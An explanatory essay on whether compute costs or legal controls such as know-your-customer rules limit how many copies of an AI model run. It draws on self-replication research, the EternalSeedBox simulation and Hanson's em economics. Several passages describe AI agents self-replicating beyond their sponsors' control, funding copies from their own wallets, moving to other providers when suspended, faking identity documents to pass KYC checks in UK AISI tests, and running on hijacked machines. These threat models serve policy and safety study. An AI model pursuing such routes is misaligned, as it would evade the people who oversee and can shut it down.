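# Compute Costs and Legal Controls as Limits on the Spread of AI Model Copies

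## What a copy of an AI model is and what it takes to run one

Training an AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude produces a very large file of numbers, called weights. The weights determine how the model turns the text it receives into the text it produces, and anyone who has the file can run the model on suitable hardware. Copying the file costs almost nothing, but running the model takes chips, memory, power and networking, collectively called compute. Someone has to pay for that compute for as long as the model runs.

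Every running copy of an AI model costs money, and some conclude that no other limit on the number of copies is needed, since copies that nobody pays for stop running. Others object that the price keeps changing, that a copy can run on hardware without the owner's consent, or that cost stops the wrong copies, ending a hobbyist's experiment but not a profitable fraud. They think the law must limit the number, with binding rules on who may copy, hold or run a model, or supply the compute for it. Both sides talk about "copies", a word that covers several different things.

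### Stored copies, running copies and sessions

A stored copy of a model is a set of weights on a disk. It does nothing until someone loads it, and making another means copying a large file. The weights of Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, take up about a terabyte. LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026) compares ways of sending them from one group of machines to another. Going through a disk takes several minutes, a broadcast over the cluster's internal links takes about 50 seconds, and the fastest direct transfer takes about 1.2 seconds. On PyPI's *Checkpoint Engine* page, Moonshot's engineers report that updating the model across thousands of GPUs, the graphics chips on which most large models run, takes about 20 seconds.

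Those times come from data centres with very fast internal links. Over a home connection of 100 megabits a second, a terabyte takes roughly 22 hours to copy, which is slow but feasible. More importantly, the engineers were overwriting weights on chips they already had running, so the times leave out getting and setting up the hardware, which is the main expense.

A running copy is a set of weights loaded on hardware and producing output. To start one, an operator reads the weights from disk into the memory of a GPU or similar accelerator chip. Operators typically split a large model across several GPUs, and *WarmServe* (2025), a design for serving many models from one cluster, starts from this practice. The weights must stay in that memory because the model uses them for every token, the word or part of a word that it handles in one step. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026)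 give the example of an 11-token text, which takes 11 passes through the same weights.

So a running copy occupies its chips even when nobody is using it, which is often. *C2CServe* (2026), another serving system, draws on a three-week record of 89 models at the Chinese company Alibaba, in which the median active model was idle for 96% of the hours. An operator can take an idle copy off the chips and put it back when a request arrives. One test of *ModelLess* (2026), a system for sharing GPUs among little-used models, replayed a week's traffic and had a service release its GPUs after 60 seconds without a request. This freed 47.8% of the GPU time, but each card had to be reactivated about 99 times a day. Each time, the user has to wait while the system reloads the weights and sets up the serving software.

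An operator can turn a running copy back into a stored one in about a minute and restart it later. Running costs limit how many copies work at once, but they hardly limit the number of stored copies that could be started once somebody finds the money.

A session is one conversation or task that a running copy serves. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) explains that each conversation runs in isolation from all the others, and that the model lies dormant after it answers until the user writes again. During that pause, the chips can serve other users. Serving software also handles many requests in one batch, so users can share chips even while the model is answering them.

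What each session does need is some memory of its own, for intermediate results from the text so far. How many sessions fit on a chip follows from a short formula in *Dual-Pool Token-Budget Routing for Cost-Efficient and Reliable LLM Serving* (2026):

$$n = \left\lfloor \frac{uG - W}{S} \right\rfloor$$

Here $n$ is the number of sessions, $G$ the chip's memory, $u$ the share of it the serving software may use, $W$ the memory the weights take up, and $S$ the memory the operator reserves for each session. The brackets round the result down to a whole number. In an example with Llama-3-70B, a model from Meta, the same memory holds 16 sessions of up to 64,000 tokens or 128 sessions of up to 8,000, so an operator who accepts only shorter conversations can serve eight times as many people without buying more hardware. An extra session needs far less memory than an extra running copy because the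 weights are counted only once, however many sessions there are.

This makes "the number of copies" hard to define. One running copy can hold a hundred conversations. A conversation can also pass through several running copies. Beckmann and Butlin repeat an illustration in which a provider sends one turn to a server in New York, the next to Texas and the third to California. Philosophers who ask which of these things might have a mind have listed even more candidates. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) records six possibilities for what an AI's "self" might be, including the weights, a single instance, all the instances together and the character they all present. In Lehigh University's lecture notice, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers favors the conversation, saying that we talk to a virtual entity bound to a thread of memory, whatever hardware runs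 it.

Counting AI agents is also difficult in law. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection, and ask whether the family now has eighteen agents or one. They count by goals, because a penalty deters only if it frustrates the goals of whatever it falls on. Counting by hardware gives a different answer, since all eighteen could be sessions on a single running copy of the model, in which case the extra seventeen would add very little to the computing bill.

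Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, counts digital minds as users encounter them, so one model on one GPU cluster may count as a hundred "virtual friends". On this count, Shiller expects there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and thinks compute is unlikely to be a hard limit on their number. That may well be right, but these units are closer to sessions than to running copies, and sessions are cheap by comparison. Running copies are the better measure for estimating costs because hardware costs depend on them, though sessions may matter more for estimating harm, since a fraudster with one running copy can deceive a hundred people at once.

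### Three kinds of proliferation

Proliferation can mean growth in the number of running copies or in the number of parties able to run them. It happens in three ways, and a different party pays in each.

The most ordinary way to get more copies of a model is for its owner to run them, which doesn't give anyone else the ability to run the model. Cloud companies do this constantly. *SageServe* (2025) is a system that forecasts traffic and starts or stops copies in different regions to match. Its evaluation covered four models, three regions and more than ten million requests. The owner pays for the GPUs and hopes to recover the money from customers, so the number of copies follows demand.

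Weights can also reach more holders when the developer publishes or sells them, or when someone steals them. Some very large models are open-weight, meaning that anyone may download their weights. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen models for the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Seven were open-weight, and the largest of these had a trillion parameters. They also cite data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests on to many models, showing that open models accounted for about a third of its tokens in late 2025. That figure measures use rather than the number of holders, and a few hosting companies could be processing most of those tokens. Each new holder pays for its own compute, at no cost to the original developer. Storing the weights without running them takes little disk space, so the number of holders can grow a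 lot before anyone has to pay to run the model.

An AI agent self-replicates when it sets up another running copy of itself without human help. An agent is a model together with software that lets it act, such as by typing commands or renting a server. Liu and colleagues count a case as self-replication only if the agent puts "a complete, functional replica" on another machine without supervision. The agent can pay for the copy's computing through a human sponsor's account or from its own funds, or it can leave the cost to a stranger whose machine it has broken into.

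Software that pays for its own copies already exists in a simple form. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) presents EternalSeedBox, a server program that rents a new commercial machine with Bitcoin each time it reproduces. Earlier self-copying programs, such as those in the Tierra simulation, competed for memory and processor time inside a virtual world, whereas EternalSeedBox spends real money. Because it rents ordinary virtual servers and a large AI model needs accelerators, its payment method applies to AI agents more readily than its costs do.

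Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, sort agents largely by who pays. At the lowest level, a sponsor supplies the accounts, compute and means of payment, and can stop the agent by shutting down the process or revoking the credentials. At the next level, the agent controls its own funds and earns enough to cover its costs. It begins to set up copies elsewhere only after that. They add that the developer can hinder further copying by withdrawing the funds if all copies draw on one wallet that the developer set up, but not if each copy has its own. They expect shared wallets to come earlier, because developers profit from them.

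### Self-hosted and provider-hosted agents

How anyone can stop an agent depends largely on where its model runs. A self-hosted agent uses weights on a machine that it or its operator controls. A provider-hosted agent is a much smaller program that sends text over the internet to a company that runs the model, then acts on the reply. When a provider-hosted agent copies itself, it copies this program but not the model's weights. Qu and colleagues describe agents that send their code and configuration to a newly rented server and buy inference, the running of the model, from outside services, some of which accept cryptocurrency.

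The provider can suspend such an agent's account or slow down its requests, and a suspension also stops every descendant on the same account. Qu and colleagues list these measures among the risks that agents already face, and argue that the measures give developers a reason to build agents that depend less on any one platform. An agent with money might open an account with a competitor, so one company's refusal may not stop it unless other providers also refuse.

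Studies of self-replication define a copy differently, which makes their results hard to compare. In *RepliBench*, a set of tests from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the hardest copying task requires the new copy to serve a set of model weights and run an agent script. In *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025), agents only have to duplicate their own code or program file. The test machines have about a gigabyte of disk, which is enough for a program but far too little for a large model's weights. The SOCK scale runs from plain file copying at level 0 up to remote machines and whole networks, but the tasks go no further than a neighbouring container, a walled-off compartment on the same network. Passing them is evidence that an agent can spread its program, but not that it could get away from its provider.

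A model provider can't cut off an agent that hosts its own copy, but the agent has to pay for the hardware. A provider spreads its chips over many customers and can charge each for what it uses. An agent running its own copy also pays for idle hours, which, judging by the Alibaba record, can make up most of the day. It must also obtain the weights, which it can download if the model is open-weight but would generally have to steal from the developer if the model is proprietary.

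### What a self-hosted copy needs

UK AISI divides self-replication into four skills: obtaining the weights, deploying them on new machines, acquiring money or compute, and keeping access to those resources while staying outside human control. The physical and commercial requirements of these skills apply to any self-hosted copy, whoever sets it up.

| What the copy needs | Where money acts | Where law can act |
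|---|---|---|
| Weights | Free to download for open-weight models; storage costs little | Rules on publishing, selling or holding weights; penalties for theft |
| Accelerator memory | Purchase or rent, due in idle hours as well | Rules on who may buy or rent the chips |
| Serving software | Free versions exist | Very little, since lawful users run the same programs |
| Power | An electricity bill, usually inside the rent | Duties on data-centre operators |
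| Network connection | Usually inside the rent | Orders to disconnect a machine |
| An account with a host, or a machine of its own | Deposits and regular payments | Identity checks, suspension of accounts, seizure of machines |

Financial limits on running a copy come mainly from hourly costs. Qu and colleagues include these in the operating cost, along with payments for outside tools, transaction fees and the cost of failed attempts. A copy breaks even when its expected revenue covers the total. The weights and serving software add little to that total, so any limit on who holds the weights would have to come from something other than the running cost.

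Legal controls work best where a copy has to deal with a company. Know-your-customer rules require a provider to verify who is renting its compute, much as banks verify who opens an account. Arbel and colleagues use the banking rules as their model for tying each AI's actions to an identifiable human. UK AISI tested whether agents could get past a simple know-your-customer check by fabricating a selfie and a matching identity card. All of them failed, but the institute expected later models to do substantially better because image generators had improved since the tests.

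Closing an agent's hosting account can stop it even if it has plenty of money. Qu and colleagues point out that an agent tied to one host stops when the host shuts it down, whereas nobody can disable a cryptocurrency wallet at the protocol level. An agent that breaks into a stranger's machine pays no rent and faces no identity check, but it still has to find enough accelerator memory to hold the weights. Most computers do not have enough for a large model.

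## The case that compute costs limit the number of copies

The argument that compute costs limit the number of copies starts with the fact that every running copy has an operating cost. Rented hardware, for example, costs money even when the copy has no work. If a copy's earnings don't cover its operating cost, either a sponsor pays the difference or the copy stops when its money runs out. Extra copies of a model can do the same jobs on the same kinds of chips, so each new one takes work from the others and bids against them for hardware. On this argument, growth ends when the next copy would earn less than it costs to run.

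A limit based on compute costs needs very little administration. Nobody has to find the copies, count them or order anyone to switch them off, because hosting companies cut off customers who don't pay and can do so without knowing that a customer is an AI.

### Breaking even

Qu and colleagues give the condition that an agent has to meet to fund itself:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \geq I + T + S + F + W$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[R]$ is the agent's expected revenue over some period, such as a day or a week, and the right-hand side is its operating cost over the same period. The cost has five parts:

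- $I$ is inference, which means GPU time for an agent that hosts its own model and a charge per token for one that buys from a provider.
- $T$ is the price of outside tools and of paid access to other models.
- $S$ is the rent for servers and storage.
- $F$ is the fees on cryptocurrency payments.
- $W$ is the inference and tool use that the agent wastes on failed attempts.

Failed attempts can make an agent unprofitable. If it spends $2 on each attempt at a job and one attempt in five succeeds, each paid job costs it $10 on average. An agent that charges $5 per job would then lose money, even though its price is more than twice the cost of a single attempt.

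Compute costs limit self-hosted copies the most, because self-hosting costs money even during idle hours. This is an advantage of the cost limit, since no model provider can cut those copies off.

Meeting the condition on average doesn't guarantee survival, because an agent with little savings can go bankrupt in one bad week. Qu and colleagues have the agent keep reserves for this reason. They also point out that the agent doesn't have to be profitable at every task or all the time. It could do one narrow kind of work, or run only when the work pays.

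An AI agent needs more money to copy itself than to keep running. In the scheme Qu and colleagues describe, an agent reproduces only after its savings exceed a "replication budget", enough to rent another machine and set up a copy there. An agent that earns only enough to cover its own costs could run for years without being able to afford a second copy. Qu and colleagues accept that costs may exceed revenue for now, and think this helps explain why no fully self-funding, self-copying agents exist yet. They expect this obstacle to delay such agents rather than prevent them.

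### Where growth stops

The break-even condition applies to one copy. A limit on the number of copies also depends on what the copies do to one another's earnings. Let $N$ be the number of running copies, $r(N)$ the average amount each earns per day when $N$ are running, and $c$ the daily operating cost of each. If the copies are interchangeable and share the work evenly, growth stops where

$$r(N) = c$$

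This is the free-entry condition from textbook economics, which would also predict the number of taxis in a city that does not require taxi licences. If there are fewer copies than this, each one earns a surplus that can pay for another, and if there are more, the copies lose money and some stop running. Strictly, $c$ should include the cost of setting up a copy, spread over the time it runs, because otherwise the copies would not earn enough to replace those that fail.

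The condition limits the number of copies only if $r(N)$ falls as $N$ rises. Qu and colleagues give one reason to expect this. They think self-funding agents would push down pay for work that divides into standard digital tasks, such as much remote programming, because the agents can work around the clock and copy themselves cheaply. Their concern is for human freelancers, but lower pay would also cut the agents' revenue.

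Spare capacity is another reason not to run more copies. One running copy can serve many sessions, and the median model in the Alibaba record was idle for most hours. While existing copies have room, they can take new jobs, and another running copy would add costs without adding revenue.

The cost of each copy may also rise with the number of copies. Chips, power and data-centre space take time to build, so in the short run, running more copies means outbidding other users for the existing supply. Growth then stops when $r(N) = c(N)$, at a smaller number of copies than if the cost were fixed. The table shows the difference using invented numbers. Each copy earns $50 a day, minus 10 cents for every copy running. Each copy costs either a fixed $20 a day or $20 plus 5 cents for every copy running.

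| Running copies | Daily revenue per copy | Surplus at a fixed cost of $20 | Cost when hardware is scarce | Surplus when hardware is scarce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $40 | $20 | $25 | $15 |
| 200 | $30 | $10 | $30 | $0 |
| 300 | $20 | $0 | $35 | –$15 |
| 400 | $10 | –$10 | $40 | –$30 |

At a fixed cost growth stops at 300 copies, and with scarce hardware it stops at 200.

The number of copies also depends on who owns them. It reaches 300, where total profit is zero, if each copy, or each copy's owner, considers only its own earnings. A single owner who wanted to maximize profit would stop at 150 copies, where total profit peaks at $2,250 a day, because each additional copy would reduce the others' profits by more than it added in profit of its own.

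A developer could also take a share of its copies' earnings. Qu and colleagues describe a form of this that they call taxation. When the balance in a copy's private wallet passes a threshold, the copy sends part of the surplus to a wallet it shares with the developer. This would slow growth, since the copies would have less to spend on new ones. But it would barely change the number of copies at which growth stops, because a copy that only breaks even has no surplus to tax.

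The limit could still be in the millions of copies, because copies that take over work now done by people might spread a long way before their earnings fell much. Any fall in $c$ would raise the limit further. The argument gives good grounds for expecting growth to stop somewhere, but the stopping point can't yet be estimated. An estimate would need figures for both revenue and cost, and Qu and colleagues report that no comprehensive benchmark yet measures the two together.

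### A fleet of servers that paid its own rent

EternalSeedBox, the program that rents servers with Bitcoin, implements several steps of the argument. For *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, Matei Dogariu and Johan Pouwelse ran its code on a private copy of the Bitcoin network and a simulated version of the marketplace where it rents machines. They simulated file-sharing servers, not language models, so the results can show how a population behaves when its members have to pay rent, but not how much an AI agent would earn.

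Renting each server costs 98 euros for 30 days, or about 3.27 euros a day. Every twelve hours, the server checks how many days of rent it can afford. If its lease has less than 30 days to run, it buys more time. If it can afford a new server and still keep a reserve, it rents one, installs its own code there and passes on part of its Bitcoin. If it has less than two days left, it sends its remaining Bitcoin to the richest server it has a record of and lets the lease expire.

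The reserve is 90 days' rent at the default setting. A parent holding enough for $R$ days pays for the new server's first 30 days and hands over 40% of whatever it holds beyond 60 days' rent, which leaves it with

$$R' = R - 30 - 0.4(R - 60) = 0.6R - 6$$

For $R'$ to be at least 90, $R$ must be at least 160. A server therefore copies itself only when it has more than five months' rent, well above what it needs to keep running.

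In one run, Dogariu and Pouwelse gave the first server 10,000 euros, and the fleet had no income after that. It grew to 33 servers, all started within the first 25 days. The first closed on day 49, and the last expired on day 153, when the fleet ran out of capital. At the rent the fleet paid, 10,000 euros buys about 3,061 days of server time, enough to run one server for more than eight years or 102 servers for a month. The money limited the total running time, and the peak of 33 came from the rules on reserves and inheritance. A sponsor's lump sum would likewise cap the total running time of AI copies, but the sponsor could still run a great many for a short time.

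The other run had simulated income. It lasted 510 days, and the fleet held between roughly 40 and 80 servers, with 268 births and 190 deaths. Dogariu and Pouwelse imposed this range, so it doesn't show that the fleet settled at the size its income could support. Their computer could handle only about 60 servers reliably, and they cut off all income when the fleet reached 60 and restored it when the number had fallen to 40.

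They also set the income at ten times the rent, because the simulated Bitcoin network lost about half of the payments. After those losses, the average server still received around five times what it needed. The total payout grew with the fleet, so a server's average income, $r(N)$, stayed about the same however many others there were. The rent, $c$, was also fixed, and far below $r(N)$. No value of $N$ makes the two equal, so the run couldn't test whether competition for income stops growth.

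The pauses in income are more informative. Rent still came due, and the fleet shrank from peaks of 70 to 83 servers to about 40 without anyone choosing which servers to close. Each time, the fleet had first passed the cut-off of 60 by ten or more, presumably because servers with savings kept copying themselves after their income stopped. A population can therefore stay above the level its income supports until its savings run out.

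Running short of money didn't favor careful servers, either. Each new server inherits a "caution" setting from its parent, with a small random change, and a more cautious server keeps a larger reserve before it copies itself. While income flowed, the less cautious half made copies about 50% faster. When income paused, the more cautious half had a slightly higher death rate, even though its larger reserves should have helped it last longer. Dogariu and Pouwelse suspect that the pauses were too short for the savings to help. This is only one simulation, but it is some evidence against the idea that financial pressure will leave only prudent copies running.

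Outside the simulation, the fleet would struggle to earn anything close to its rent. Dogariu and Pouwelse estimate that its storage costs 241 euros per terabyte per month, compared with 20 to 25 euros for commercial storage. A server with 400 gigabytes that charged 25 euros per terabyte would earn 10 euros a month and owe 98 in rent. The comparison is slightly unfair because the commercial price excludes bandwidth and computing, but the gap is wide. The fleet could survive only on customers who pay far more than the usual rate, perhaps to store files that other hosts refuse. A self-hosted AI copy has a similar disadvantage when it rents hardware at retail prices and sells the same work as a large provider.

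The fleet also rents all its servers through one marketplace, so a price rise there would slow all copying. The simulation kept the rent constant, but a real fleet could drive up its own rent if it became a large part of its supplier's business.

### Compute as food

The AI Rights Institute, which campaigns for AI rights as a way to protect people, also starts from AI systems' dependence on compute, but uses it mainly to argue about behavior. Its *What We Believe and What We Don't Believe* compares this dependence to the human need for food, shelter and air. People with a bad record find it harder to get work, insurance or a loan, and this deters most people from behaving badly. The Institute wants reputation tracking and legal liability to discipline AI systems that act on their own in the same way. A system that behaved badly would lose the income it needs to buy compute.

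The Institute adds that people who supply compute to malicious systems could be liable for the damage, but it thinks making them carry all the liability would only push the problem underground. Reputation and liability could keep copies honest without reducing their number, and the Institute does not claim that they would reduce it.

In *AI Legal Personhood*, P.A. Lopez, who writes for the Institute, proposes a legal status called "Digital Entity" for AI systems that pass a long assessment of their behavior. Such a system could own property and choose its clients, and it would have to pay its own hosting bills at market rates, without subsidies. Lopez writes that this requirement "prevents unlimited replication", but doesn't specify an equilibrium or the number of copies at which replication would stop.

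Lopez gives reasons why extra copies would earn less. A system that copies itself creates its own competitors, and the copies may develop different goals. They also can't inherit its reputation, since his proposed public ledger would record each system's conduct separately. A new copy would start with no record and a full hosting bill, and would have to win clients away from systems those clients already trust. If so, the newest copy earns less than the average, and growth stops earlier than $r(N) = c$ implies.

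Lopez overstates the point about competitors. He may be right that unlimited copying is "economic suicide", but a system that shares a wallet with its copies can gain from making many of them. In the invented example, total profit kept rising up to the 150th copy. The reputation argument depends on a ledger that doesn't exist yet and on clients checking it.

His cost figures are also unreliable. He estimates that one instance of a large model might cost thousands of dollars a day to run and that a thousand copies might cost millions a year, but even at $1,000 a day each, a thousand copies would cost $365 million a year. At the electricity prices he quotes, 10 to 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, $1,000 a day pays for about 280 to 420 kilowatts of continuous power. That seems closer to the power use of a whole service with many users than to that of one copy running on a few GPUs. His argument is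 stronger the higher the costs are, so these figures can't show where the limit is.

Lopez calls market forces the primary constraint but keeps legal rules for the cases they miss. One of the principles in his assessment allows limits on reproduction when a system's copies threaten everyone else's access to computing. New copies would inherit the legal restrictions on the system that made them, so a system couldn't escape its restrictions by copying itself. The law would also require each system to have liability insurance before it could start work, which would add to the cost of every copy.

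RNWY, a reputation-tracking project that the Institute says it is building, sums up the economic side of his proposal as "miss a hosting payment and you're done". RNWY's *Should AI Have Property Rights* (2026) also lists objections, including that companies might shift blame onto AI "shells" that own nothing. A shell still has to pay for its compute, or find someone who will, but a court can't collect damages from it, so liability would do little to discipline it.

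In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, which Lopez relies on, Salib and Goldstein (2026) find a related weakness in legal penalties. An AI that expects its owners to switch it off has little to lose by breaking a rule. They propose giving AIs the right to hold property, make contracts and sue, so that peaceful trade is worth more to the AIs than conflict. In one of their examples, people give an AI computing power in return for a cancer cure. Their aim is to prevent violence between humans and AIs, but such a deal could also increase the number of copies if the AI spent the compute on running more of them.

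### What the argument assumes

This case depends on each copy having to pay for its own compute. A copy running on a stranger's machine pays no rent, so the cost to the machine's owner doesn't limit it. The limit is also weaker when copies share money. If each copy costs $20 a day to run, one that earns $120 a day can support itself and five others that earn nothing, so only the group as a whole has to break even.

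Costs also have to stay high enough relative to earnings that some copies can't meet them. If a copy cost a few cents a day to run, almost any income would cover it. Growth would still stop somewhere, but perhaps at a number far too high to be a useful limit.

Finally, the argument assumes that nobody can subsidise unprofitable copies for long. But a company may run a service at a loss to win customers, and Qu and colleagues suggest that some developers will release self-funding agents as open-ended experiments, much as others released Bitcoin. With a subsidy of $s$ per copy per day, growth stops where $r(N) + s = c$. In the invented example with a fixed cost, $10 a day raises the number of copies from 300 to 400 for as long as the sponsor spends $4,000 a day. Lopez rules this out by requiring market rates and no subsidies, but somebody would have to enforce that requirement, and a ban on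 paying for an AI's compute would itself be a legal control.

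## The case that a cost limit is not a safe limit

Even if the number of copies stops growing at break-even, that limit may not protect anyone. The break-even number depends on the cost of hardware, which has fallen for decades, and on what copies can earn, which may have little to do with how much damage they cause. Much of the writing on this is about "digital minds", software with something like a person's abilities, rather than today's language models. The economic arguments in that writing apply to AI copies to the extent that the copies can do a worker's job.

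### How far the limit moves

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that manufacturers can keep adding hardware as long as the hardware's output covers its cost. The first few digital minds might be expensive, but the population could then grow exponentially or faster until some other constraint stops it. A software population could change as much in part of a human lifetime as a human population would in centuries.

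This is still the free-entry condition, $r(N) = c$, but with a cost that falls over time. The effect of a fall in $c$ depends on how quickly extra copies push down one another's earnings. Economists often describe this with a curve of the form

$$r(N) = A N^{-1/e}$$

Here $A$ sets the overall level of demand, and $e$ is its elasticity, the percentage by which the number of copies in work rises when the pay per copy falls by 1%. Setting revenue equal to cost gives the number at which growth stops:

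$$N^* = \left(\frac{A}{c}\right)^e$$

The table illustrates what happens when the cost falls to a tenth of its earlier level. It uses invented values of $e$, so it is not a forecast.

| Elasticity $e$ | Number of copies | Total spending on running them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Rises about 3 times | Falls to about a third |
| 1 | Rises 10 times | Stays the same |
| 1.5 | Rises about 32 times | Rises about 3 times |

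When $e$ is above 1, total spending grows as each copy gets cheaper, which gives chipmakers and power companies a reason to expand.

Demand for copies never runs out on this curve, but in reality it might. In the earlier invented example, each extra copy cut every copy's daily revenue by 10 cents. A fall in cost from $20 to $2 would then raise the number of copies only from 300 to 480, and even free hardware wouldn't support more than 500. So how far the limit moves depends a lot on whether copies can run out of useful work.

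A shortage of hardware would also limit the number of copies, but perhaps not for long. According to Cold Takes' *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, digital people could do most of the work of making computers, including designing chips and solar panels and directing the robots in mines and factories. More copies would then lower the price of hardware, rather than raise it by bidding against each other for a fixed supply. This depends on robots that can run a mine, though, and it wouldn't relieve a shortage in the year or two before new factories open.

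### Copied minds and falling wages

The economist Robin Hanson has worked out in the most detail where this kind of growth might lead. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson 1994) imagines a contract lawyer who has become an upload, a person running as software after a brain scan. She agrees to be copied if the copy could earn enough to find life worth living. A lender can pay for the copy's hardware in return for part of its wages. Copying continues until the pay of contract lawyers falls to the lowest wage that some capable upload will accept. Even if most uploads refused to be copied, a few willing ones could fill the profession, as long as they didn't conspire to keep wages up.

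In an interview with Gizmodo, Hanson listed what the wage for each kind of job would have to cover. In symbols, it is

$$w = h + \frac{T}{n} + m$$

where $h$ is the cost of renting and running the hardware, $T$ the cost of training one mind for the job, $n$ the number of trained copies, and $m$ whatever extra pay it takes to get two productive minds to compete for the work. The middle term shrinks as the population grows. If training costs $1 million, each of a thousand copies has to earn back $1,000, but each of a million copies has to earn back only $1. A large population can therefore get by on lower pay than a small one, at least until hardware becomes scarce.

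In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) calls these minds ems, short for emulations. He expects almost all wages to fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities once a thousand scanned people compete for jobs and their minds can be adjusted in a thousand useful ways. In the chapter *Variations*, he describes wages that keep falling with the price of computing, so that the em population, weighted by running speed, grows even faster than the em economy.

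Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, builds a growth model in which machines can replace workers. Investors start paying for machine workers once these earn as much as ordinary computers of the same price. From then on, the yearly wage follows the price of a computer:

$$w = (i + d)P$$

Here $P$ is the price, $i$ the interest rate and $d$ the yearly rate at which the price is falling. The formula includes $d$ because the owner's hardware loses value while it works. At 10% interest and a 30% yearly price decline, a $10,000 machine has to earn about $4,000 a year.

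In his main example, computer prices halve every two years. World output doubles every 16 years without machine workers and every 18 months with them. Because each machine worker keeps getting cheaper, their number grows faster than output, doubling about every ten months at these rates. Growth is slower if customers still want people for some jobs. In one version of that case, output doubles every 27 months.

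The predicted speed of growth is the weakest part of Hanson's account. In his model, new hardware starts work instantly and never wears out. He also cites his own projection from historical trends that world output would start doubling every one or two years around 2025, with large uncertainty. That date has passed, and world output still takes decades to double. In *The Age of Em* he expects a doubling time of a few weeks, based partly on how long factories take to produce their own mass in goods. The argument that competition pushes pay towards cost is much stronger than these forecasts.

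If he is right about wages, reaching the limit could itself be harmful. People who do the same work as the machines would earn roughly what it costs to run one, and Shulman and Bostrom warn that humans may not be able to live on that. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* comes to a similar conclusion for the long run, when land and energy become the main constraints. In the short run, a shortage of other equipment could push wages down, but better technology might keep them steady or raise them.

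Hanson is not alarmed. Total wealth would rise, and people who owned shares in the firms that lend to uploads could get richer even as their wages fell. He would rather tax copying than ban it. But without such a tax or another transfer, people who live mainly on their wages would share little of that wealth.

### Estimating the number of digital minds

Shulman, Bostrom and Hanson describe where growth could lead, but they don't estimate how many copies people would want. Shiller makes such an estimate for digital minds up to 2050 in a study for the research group Rethink Priorities. To count as a digital mind, an AI system has to show several of five traits: lasting goals, a stable personality, the ability to act in an environment, the ability to learn, and general intelligence. Many useful AI systems would not qualify, so his figures don't cover all AI copies.

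Shiller estimates demand by going through possible uses, including virtual friends, robot pets and simulated people. For each, he guesses when a workable product will arrive, how many customers it could have and how quickly they will adopt it, then adds up the results. He estimates supply by projecting the total computing power of the world's AI chips, assuming that digital minds get some share of it, and dividing by what each mind needs. The last column below uses his moderate projection for chips and a share of 0.01%, and assumes each mind needs as much computing power as Llama-2 7B, a small language model, uses to process 100 tokens a second.

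| Year | Demand, median | Demand, high estimate | Number the compute could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 4.8 million | 2.3 billion | 44 million |
| 2035 | 253 million | 20 billion | 532 million |
| 2040 | 561 million | 43 billion | 1.7 billion |
| 2045 | 874 million | 63 billion | 2.2 billion |
| 2050 | 1.3 billion | 91 billion | 2.3 billion |

One ten-thousandth of the world's AI compute is enough to meet the median demand in every year, so Shiller doesn't expect compute to be a hard limit. He adds that if demand did exceed supply, companies would make more chips and use existing ones more fully.

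The conclusion depends on how much computing a mind needs. Shiller also tries a benchmark of $10^{15}$ operations a second, an estimate for the whole human brain. At that rate, the same share of compute supports only about 3 million minds in 2050. Running 1.3 billion such minds at once would take about 4% of all AI compute in his moderate projection, which is a large but possible share. Many minds would also be idle most of the time. He expects a virtual friend, for example, to run for about six hours a week. Running the high estimate of 91 billion minds at once would take nearly three times all AI compute, so compute could still impose a hard limit if minds turn out to be both popular and computationally demanding.

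Shiller's finding is compatible with the break-even condition. It suggests that growth would stop mainly because people had enough digital minds, while running another was still cheap. He expects this for companions, because people have limited time for them, but sees no clear ceiling for research, where extra copies could keep finding work to do. He allows that cost could still limit some "more indulgent uses". He says his inputs are guesses, and the plausible totals span several orders of magnitude. His estimates are still good reason not to rely on the price of compute to keep the number of digital minds small.

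### Profitable copies and harmful copies

Even a limit that stayed low could let harmful copies survive, because the break-even condition leaves out damage to other people. Suppose a copy costs $20 a day to run. One copy earns $15 a day translating documents honestly, and another takes $60 a day from victims of fraud. The first shuts down for lack of money, while the second has $40 a day left to spend on more copies.

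Fraud can also be cheaper than honest work. An agent that takes payment in advance and never does the job spends nothing on failed attempts. But fraud is also limited, because victims learn and fraudsters compete for them. Lower costs would also help honest copies. At $10 a day the translator survives, so fraudulent copies could become a smaller share of all copies even as their number rises.

Theft can make harmful copying profitable too. Hanson warns that pirates who steal a single copy of an upload might make millions more and force them to work in hiding. The pirates would have paid nothing for the training, so they could break even at a lower wage than the lawful owner.

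Some harmful copies don't need to earn anything. A sponsor who wants to spread propaganda or attack a power grid may be willing to cover the running cost. At $20 a day per copy, $1 million keeps 137 copies running for a year. At $2 a day it keeps 1,370 running, whatever the elasticity of demand, because the sponsor isn't selling anything. The cost limit restrains sponsors with little money, whether their intentions are good or bad.

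If digital minds can be harmed, the cost limit could also harm the copies, since it works by shutting down those that can't pay. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to often erase "obsolete" minds and give their hardware to newer ones, which could mean enormous numbers of short lives. In *The Age of Em*, most ems are temporary copies that end after a short task. Hanson thinks they would see this as forgetting part of a day rather than as dying. But a mind that did fear its end would have little protection in a market where its hardware could be used more profitably.

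### Which copies multiply

Competition could also change what the copies are like, but only if they differ in ways that they pass on. Copies with the same weights could still differ in their instructions, stored memories or further training.

Hanson expects uploads that are reluctant to copy themselves to become a shrinking share of the population. Those that copy themselves just because they like having copies would multiply for a while, then lose out because too many of the copies wouldn't earn back their cost. In the long run, the uploads that invest most profitably, whether in new copies or in anything else, would win out. Lenders could speed this up by choosing capable workers with extreme and pliable values, who are the most likely to repay.

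Even if compute costs eventually bankrupt a surge of reckless copies, the copies can do a lot of damage first. In the EternalSeedBox simulation, pauses in income didn't eliminate the less cautious, faster-copying servers.

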